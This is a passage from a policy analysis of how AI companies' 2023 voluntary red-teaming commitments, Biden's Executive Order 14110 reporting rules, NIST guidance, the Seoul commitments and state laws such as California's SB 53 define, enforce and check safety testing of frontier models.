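The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, and they set no date for reviewing the text before then. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) credited the companies with "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but warned that American legislation could take a long time. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded one of the measures meant to follow them, Biden's executive order on AI.

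A better argument for leaving the testing loosely defined is that nobody yet knew how to define it well. The July text describes safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". A pass mark would probably have been arbitrary, and might have encouraged companies to train their models for one particular test.

The companies planned to fill in the details later by joining a forum, under commitment 2, to develop and adopt shared standards. According to Microsoft's paper, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to help set up a forum to recommend standards that were "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". They would report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023. Ee and O'Brien record that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum five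 days after the announcement, at first without Amazon, Meta and Inflection.

The science is immature, which explains why there is no pass mark but not most of the other gaps. A company can publish how many people attacked its model, for how long, and which version they tested without any further research. It can also write down in advance which result would make it delay a launch, even if other companies would choose a different one.

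Those gaps more likely came from negotiation. Bender suggested that the vague wording reflected what the companies would accept. A New York Times report, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the terms as largely "the lowest common denominator", which every company could interpret in its own way. Microsoft's separate paper is consistent with this explanation, because it shows that at least one signatory was willing to put "prior to release" in writing.

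### Could anyone enforce it?

The commitments contain no enforcement mechanism, but breaking them may still have legal consequences. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as such a practice.

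Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, based much of her defence of the commitments on this power. She had been critical at first, telling Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". A few days later Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that testing and reporting would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence. She added that a voluntary promise avoids a First Amendment risk. A court had struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech, and a law that forced AI companies to open up their data and models might meet the same objection.

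Her argument works best for the checkable parts of the promise. If a company used no outside testers for a model that was clearly in scope, or published no report on it, the FTC could compare the company's promise with its conduct. A case about whether a company gave "significant attention" to self-replication would presumably be much harder to win, since the company could cite almost any amount of work as significant.

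Fist applauded the commitments but asked for ways for companies to prove they had met them, because a company can do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. Morar and Trivedi called for target dates, independent audits and agreed consequences for companies that fell short. Without these, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the promise had changed anything. Experts told the New York Times that the companies' existing practices already reflected the commitments, so some signatories may have been able to keep them by carrying on as before.

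## Checking whether companies kept the 2023 promise

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed check on the signatories two years after the White House announcement, scoring all sixteen companies on all eight commitments. Journalists and independent researchers had done rougher reviews a year earlier. These checks found some clear gaps in the companies' red-teaming, but mostly where they had promised something specific.

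### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to every company, for 480 judgements in all. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and ran an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because companies can't control what others write about them.

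A "yes" meant the researchers had found documents showing that the company did what the indicator described. A "no" could mean that the company hadn't done it, that it had published too little to show that it had, or that the researchers had missed the evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

Two of the researchers independently scored every pair of company and indicator, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers' term for this, "substantial agreement", makes it sound more impressive than it is, because about half of the final answers were "yes" and two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers clarified their criteria as disagreements came up, so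 the final scores are probably more consistent than those from the first round.

They say a core source of the disagreements was ambiguity in the commitments and in how these applied to each company. The other main source was that some companies published much more detail than others.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper. The results section of the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) gives a mean of 53.3% and a median of 50%.

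These totals are a poor measure of testing. A company whose flagship model produced no audio or images received all four points for watermarking, because it had nothing to watermark. Inflection got four of its eleven points this way. The average score on the red-teaming commitment alone was only 35%.

### The red-teaming scores

An appendix to the full version of the paper gives the criteria for the three red-teaming indicators and a reason for every score.

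| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | It distinguishes internal from external red-teaming, and the internal work covers misuse, societal risks and national security | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | It ran or joined a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and described what the outsiders did; a bug bounty doesn't count | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
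| Coverage of risks | Its red-teaming covers every risk area named in the commitment | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |

Nine companies failed on internal red-teaming, but at least six of them had published something about attacking their own models. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal exercises but failed because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe and Apple failed for much the same reason.

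The scores for external red-teaming are harder to defend. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed only because they had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at DEF CON in August 2023, the month before they signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues scored Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI on flagship models released after the event, so nobody there could have attacked those models.

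IBM hired an outside company to red-team its flagship model, Granite, but scored zero because it didn't explain how the work was done. Inflection said it had commissioned outside experts and also scored zero. On the evidence in the appendix, IBM and Inflection came closer to the promise of "independent domain experts" than some of the companies that passed.

Amazon's score of zero may be a mistake. The appendix records "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but according to a later entry in the same table, Amazon had reported using external red-teaming but didn't give the results. Perhaps the scorers thought Amazon's description was too thin to count, but they didn't give that reason.

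Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a pass for coverage. OpenAI's was based on the o1 system card, which according to Wang and colleagues described external red-teaming in all the named areas. The case for Anthropic is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave it a pass for red-teaming on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on "trust and safety". That list doesn't mention self-replication or the effects of connecting a model to tools. Elsewhere in the appendix, they credit Anthropic with publishing evaluations of self-replication, but they cite nothing on tool use. Google failed on coverage because its red-teaming didn't include tool use.

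### When a zero is not a broken promise

The companies had promised "significant attention" to five risk areas. Wang and colleagues replaced this with "full coverage", which is easier to judge but is a different standard. Under it, a company could pass by spending an afternoon on each area, but would fail if it never looked at tool use, even if it had spent a year on biological weapons.

They also quoted the July wording of the risk list for every company, but the eight companies that joined in September had signed the White House text that limits the list to risks relevant to a model's capabilities and use. Adobe's flagship, Firefly, generates images. Adobe could reasonably have decided that testing whether Firefly could copy itself to another computer was pointless, but the company would still have scored zero on coverage.

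The choice of flagship models causes a similar problem for the July signatories, whose promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier. Microsoft's flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small model well behind the best models of 2024, so Microsoft arguably hadn't promised a red-teaming regime for it. Google's flagship was Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by the cut-off. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other models may also have been in scope.

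The most serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, not what they did. They accept that a company could keep its promises and still score badly because, they write, only commitment 6, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They also accept that some secrecy is justified, such as about how a company protects its model weights. But they consider it fair to judge the companies on public evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. They add that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

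They could have made a stronger argument about red-teaming, but they seem to have overlooked that commitment 1 itself includes a promise to publish "red-teaming and safety procedures". A company that thoroughly tested an in-scope model but published nothing about its procedures broke that part of commitment 1.

Commitment 6 also required companies to publish the results of adversarial testing, so failing to disclose them meant failing to comply. Wang and colleagues found such results from only five of the 16 companies: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta had described the kinds of testing they did but not what the testers found. If the models were in scope, this is the clearest shortfall in the study. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, made a similar complaint a year after the promise, telling Transformer that "we don't actually know the results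 of their red teaming".

Conversely, a company can score full marks without testing very hard. OpenAI passed all three red-teaming indicators and the one on publishing results. None of the four measured how long the testing took, although this was publicly disputed by then.

### Self-replication, GPT-4o and bug bounties

Three complaints from the summer of 2024 about the same set of commitments show how much the wording mattered. The companies had been specific about only one of the issues raised.

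The first was about self-replication. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the companies had repeatedly failed to meet their commitments. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, although the commitments listed this ability. Meta replied that it didn't specifically test for self-replication but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

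In this reply, Meta conceded the point and offered a substitute, which has some value because a model that can break into computers unaided is better placed to spread. But a model might also copy itself without breaking into anything, for example if a user had given it access to a rented server. Meta might have done better to argue that its models weren't covered because they weren't above the industry frontier, but it didn't say this in the reply that Transformer reported. Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence of self-replication tests at both companies and found none.

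The second complaint was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

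OpenAI didn't dispute the length of the testing. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them but the timing was "squeezed". The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, and company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners and had tested extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments. Still, the preparedness team member said the team was rethinking its approach, and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

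Both sides agreed on the main fact, but that didn't settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise. The commitments set no minimum testing time, so a week of testing didn't violate them, and a day wouldn't clearly have violated them either. Critics could call OpenAI careless, but they couldn't cite a sentence it had violated, whereas Stein-Perlman could cite one that Meta had.

The third complaint was about bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find and report faults. Under commitment 4, companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include those systems in an existing bounty programme. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes that met this wording. But according to Transformer, those programmes excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and getting a model to help with misuse.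 These are among the faults that red-teamers most often look for. Stein-Perlman said that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment".

He was harsher about OpenAI, saying its programme excluded issues with its models altogether. Yet Wang and colleagues, who also relied on public information, gave OpenAI both available points for bug bounties, including one for expanding its programme to include "model issues".

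Another flaw in the bounty scores is that Wang and colleagues split commitment 4 into two indicators, although the companies had promised to do one thing or the other. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each met one indicator and scored 50%, but on a plain reading they had fully kept the promise. The average score on this commitment was 34%, even though half of the 16 companies met at least one of the alternatives.

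### Did the promise change anything?

After a year, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what progress they had made, and six replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the magazine found that companies were doing more red-teaming, but it wasn't clear whether the commitments were the reason.

The scores also don't show whether the promise changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues had no comparable scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The first group had two more months to act, but both had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The six members of the industry's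 Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports, so their lead isn't good evidence that the promise changed their behaviour.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024, and later scorings measured other things. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their published plans for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. They did not grade whether the companies followed these plans. They found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept". A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each point would score 54%, three times the median.

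The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to judging conduct. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey that five companies completed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that no company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first overall, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with external testers.

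These grades are more recent, but they don't show whether companies kept the 2023 promise. The institute chose its own indicators, so a company could gain credit for testing it never promised, or lose marks for omitting something the White House text doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues' indicators are cruder, but readers can trace each one to a sentence the companies signed.

### What Wang and colleagues recommended

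Wang and colleagues made three recommendations based on the exercise. They want commitments to be precise, stating both the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had reached it. They note, for example, that the 2023 text didn't make clear how much internal or external red-teaming the White House wanted. They suggest putting such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

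They also want commitments that fit the company. Some of the 16 signatories mostly don't build models, so it made little sense to ask them for special protection of model weights. Later White House commitments on sexual images made without consent gave companies different duties depending on the platforms they ran. For red-teaming, this would mean deciding in advance which tests an image generator needs and which a chatbot needs, to avoid later disputes about which were "relevant".

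Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify compliance. Six months after signing, for example, each company could publish a report listing what it has done under each commitment. They praised Anthropic's existing web page of this kind but didn't treat it as proof that Anthropic had met their criteria.

How useful such reports would be depends on what companies have to put in them. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done under each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) answered that it had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" for its Nova models and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for areas including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google did reply commitment by commitment, and under red-teaming it listed a $10 million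 research fund it had helped to create, a new team for content-related risks, and "ongoing red teaming" of its frontier models in areas including national security.

Neither company's account of its red-teaming included how many people had attacked the models, for how long, or what they had found. Wang and colleagues had found a similar lack of detail in companies' own progress reports, and sometimes disagreed with the claims in them. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a bug bounty without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested a standardised report in which each company would have to link specific actions to specific commitments.

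## The 2023 executive order and the reporting of red-team results

Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, but a government can demand documents. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of very large models, including the results of their red-teaming. Fifteen companies had already made voluntary promises to red-team their models.

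### What counted as red-teaming

The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and weaknesses. It "often" takes place in a controlled environment, with the developers' help. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the testing. The flaws can include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations or risks of misuse.

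Under the executive order's definition, red-teaming must be structured and must aim to find faults. An employee who informally tries a few rude prompts isn't red-teaming, and neither is a team that tests a model to get figures for an advertisement. Testing for bias counts, as does testing for weapons risks.

The words "often" and "most often" in the order's definition describe usual practice, so the adversarial element is optional. A company could ask its model a fixed list of 200 questions about viruses, just once, and argue that it had red-teamed the model. The definition also sets no minimum effort or level of access, and a company's own staff can do all the testing.

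### Who had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

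A developer can't confidently apply that definition until it has a model to test. The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that it was unclear how the government would decide which models qualified.

Biden therefore set a provisional threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

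A developer can work out in advance whether a training run will cross this line. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the run. Suppose a company has 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the arithmetic. Without it the speed is about 990 trillion. If the chips reach 40% of that in practice, the sum is:

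- 25,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^18) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or about 117 days

A 90-day run would use about 7.7 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold, while a 120-day run would exceed it. Before starting, the company knows every figure in this calculation except the 40%, which it can estimate from earlier runs and check during the run. For a biological model, 100 of the same chips would reach the lower threshold in about 29 days. That threshold is difficult to apply because it covers models trained "primarily" on biological data, and the order doesn't specify how much of the data must be biological.

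This is a much better way of deciding who is covered than the July 2023 commitments' "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Developers don't have to choose between benchmarks, and a rival's release can't take their models out of scope.

Computing power, however, is only a rough guide to danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. NIST, the government's own standards agency, also wrote in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft responding to the order, that computing power has "an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and potential misuse risks". If engineers found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, the 120-day run would take 60 days and the company would no longer have to report it, though the model would be just as dangerous.

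The threshold was also very high. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The problem was the number chosen, which the order allowed the department to change. A threshold of 10^25 would have been just as easy to calculate.

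### Did anyone have to run a test?

Companies above the reporting threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from theft and tampering. They also had to report red-team results and any steps they took in response.

The red-teaming requirement depended on guidance that NIST had yet to write. Once NIST issued it, companies would report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on that guidance. Until then, they had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These areas closely follow the list in the voluntary commitments but omit chemical and radiological risks and societal risks such as bias.

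The interim wording does not require a company to test anything. A company that had run exercises in these areas had to hand over the results, but a company that had run none could truthfully report that and comply. The later wording is a little stronger, because a report on a model's performance in testing presupposes that somebody tested it. Still, nothing in section 4.2 requires a company to run a test.

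The White House wrote near the start of the order that making AI safe "requires robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" and ways of testing for risks before people use a system. But this is one of eight principles that federal agencies had to follow when carrying out the order, and it places no duty on developers.

Critics nevertheless described the order as a testing mandate. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes and his counterparts in 19 other states objected to "mandatory testing and reporting requirements", and the Mercatus Center, a think tank, used similar language. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute went further at a hearing in March 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), where she said that developers of high-risk AI would have to "submit to government-run red teaming". They were right about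 the reporting, but section 4.2 contains no testing requirement and gives no agency the job of attacking a company's model. (Biden did tell the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating models, which may be where the idea came from.)

As with the voluntary commitments, companies didn't have to act on bad results.

A duty to report red-team results gives companies a mild reason not to look for problems, since the most thorough testers have the most to disclose. The voluntary commitments partly offset this, because a signatory whose model was covered by both the commitments and the order had promised to test it and now had to report the results to the government. A company that hadn't signed could skip the testing and report that it had no results, although that might have made officials suspicious.

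### NIST's unfinished guidance

Biden gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines for red-teaming. NIST published a first draft that month and a second in January 2025.

The second draft is far more precise than the order's definition. NIST recommends choosing red-teamers for their ability to succeed at the task, considering their expertise, their independence from the developer and any conflicting incentives. They should get a clearly defined task, a measure of success, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. The developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the team falls short, the developer should make its task easier, for example by giving it more access.

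For each exercise, NIST suggests recording the goal, the risks tested, the team's composition, its time, resources and access, and a summary of the results. A company that sent these records to the government would have disclosed most of the details about red-teaming effort that companies' public accounts omit.

However, NIST did not set a pass mark, and it left developers to consider risks against their own tolerances. Its guidelines were also voluntary and allowed alternative practices. So even with finished guidance, the government might have received results from tests that each company had adapted to suit itself.

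### The power Biden used

The order rests on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Biden didn't name a provision of the act, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified section 705 as the main one. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act.

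Opponents argued that a law about production couldn't support the supervision of a new technology. At the House hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, said that the United States already led the world in supplying AI, so there was no shortage to address, and that making companies file reports would not increase the supply. He also argued that the act did not allow the president to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

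Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that none of the 28 had become law and that a president has to act on an urgent subject when Congress won't. That is a political defence, since Congress's inaction doesn't widen the meaning of an existing law. The Commerce Department later made the better argument that the defence industry would need to build these models into its products, so the government had to know how reliable they were and what an enemy could do with them.

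The Institute for Law & AI considered the public objections "legally dubious", but thought open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and last surveyed AI in 1994. Nobody had challenged the order in court by July 2024.

Lawfare pointed out in 2026 that Biden used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, not Title I, which contains the act's core power to compel companies. That may explain why he required companies to report red-team results but not to run the tests. A power to collect information is a reasonable basis for asking what a test found, but a much weaker one for ordering a company to run it.

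Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, warned that detailed information about the most powerful models would attract foreign spies. Hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account the year before, and the more thorough a company's red-teaming was, the more useful its report would be to anyone who stole it.

### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department started with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September it proposed a rule that would have replaced the survey with a regular timetable:

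| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company gives notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it has under way or plans within six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| The company answers the department's questions, including on red-team results | 30 days after receiving them |
| The company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days |
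| The company answers follow-up questions | 7 days, unless it asks for more |

A company planning a training run for September would have had to give notice by 15 April. If the department had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, three months before the training run, when there would have been no red-team results to report. The department could have asked again after a later notice, but none of the deadlines depended on the release date, so the government might have received the results after the model was released to the public.

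The proposal made the counting more exact. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the department specified that this counts as two operations. A company that counted each step as one would have halved its total. For clusters, the threshold was 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity", or about 101,000 H100 chips. At the faster speed Nvidia lists, with sparsity, about 51,000 chips would have reached the threshold.

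The proposed rule was worded more loosely than the executive order in another respect. The order's threshold applied to a *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule's applied to a *training run* of that size. A company that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage counted. The department also left biological models for a separate survey.

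The rule no longer tied red-team results to NIST's guidance. Companies would have reported results from "relevant" testing, and the department could also have asked for other information about safety and reliability. It could therefore have asked a company why it hadn't tested for something, which is more than Biden's wording required. However, no provision would have required the company to run the test.

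The Defense Production Act would have barred the government from publishing any of this information unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The reporting duty could still have been checkable, because officials could have compared a company's answers with its internal records. But outsiders would have had no way to tell whether officials were doing so, or whether they understood the results they received.

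### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and almost a year after the department sent out its survey. The reporting rule had not taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. The government returned to the subject in June 2026 and chose a voluntary framework in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

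NIST's guidance was also unfinished, so companies never began reporting tests based on it. The agency had opened its second draft for comment five days before the revocation. NIST (2025) updated its web page about the draft on 4 February and kept inviting comments until 15 March.

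## Testing plans that companies write for themselves

In May 2024, while the Commerce Department was still preparing its reporting rule, AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework, the company's own plan for dealing with severe risks. The governments didn't specify which tests to run. California passed a law in 2025 requiring such plans from the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The 2024 agreement and the state laws list the subjects a plan must cover, and the company decides what to promise on each.

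### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

In a short passage on red-teaming in AGORA's copy of the text, the companies affirm that they will follow "current best practices", including "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats". This wording is vaguer than the White House's list of five risk areas. The scope is slightly wider than in July 2023, because the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the July clause left out models that only matched them.

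The companies promised more in Seoul about what happens when a model does badly in testing. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to monitor how close its models came to them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't bring a risk below the threshold. The companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold as vague as "unacceptably dangerous" would not meet the commitment.

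But each company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that can help a novice make a known virus, and another sets it at a model that can design a new virus without human help. Both then build models that can help novices make known viruses but can't design new ones on their own. To keep its promise, the first company has to fix its model or withhold it, while the second can release its model unchanged.

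The text's requirements for involving and informing outsiders are weak. Companies must explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics and others in assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could satisfy that paragraph by saying so. It would still have to do the external red-teaming it had promised elsewhere. Companies may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

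The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and this deadline was the easiest part of the promise to check. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling and colleagues graded them later that year, well short of the full list, since the UK government had by then added more signatories to the original sixteen. The plans also differed widely. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. It is easy to hold a company to a score it publishes, but a fixed set of questions may be a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

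The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments was about timing. Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of violating the commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

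Much of the complaint was about when the public could read the test results, but Google's reply dealt with whether anyone had tested the model. Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the Seoul text sets no date, so the parliamentarians couldn't point to a deadline that Google had missed. They could still fairly say that a safety report is much less useful once people are already using the model.

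### California makes the plan binding

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, does set a deadline (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. The law doesn't count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might therefore argue that an "experimental" version needs no report, but that argument would be hard to sustain if anyone could use the version for any purpose.

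The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Biden had used. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. This closes the gap in the Commerce Department's proposed rule that might have let a company avoid coverage by training a model in stages. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must write a framework.

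Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Several of them concern testing:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
- how it reviews those assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and to judge whether its safeguards work.

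Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Because the definition covers only these incidents, a plan could leave out discrimination altogether.

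The legislators did not mention red-teaming or set a minimum amount of testing. The word "approaches" also leaves it unclear whether a company must use outside testers, because a company that says it will consult them when it sees fit has described an approach.

A large developer's report on each model must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

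A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it departs from its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the embarrassment of losing would probably matter more than the fine.

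The law gives a company a defence for a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but no such defence for failing to follow its framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework might therefore avoid liability for a false statement about it and still be liable for not following it.

SB 53 also helps the attorney general find out about violations. If employees who work on serious safety risks have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, the company may not prevent them from reporting it to the authorities or punish them for doing so. A company's safety testers are well placed to notice when it has skipped a test.

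### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risks and comply with it, much as in California. Every frontier developer must also publish a report before deploying a new model. The final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

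Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The attorney general can sue over false statements and failures to report, but private citizens can't, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce certain other provisions.

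That office may turn out to be the most important difference from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can make rules. If it used that power to specify what a framework must say about testing, New York could add detail to its testing requirements without passing another law.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's files could see how long testers worked and what they found. But if the auditor checks the company only against the framework it wrote for itself, a company that promised very little testing can pass without doing much.

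### Did OpenAI break its own plan?

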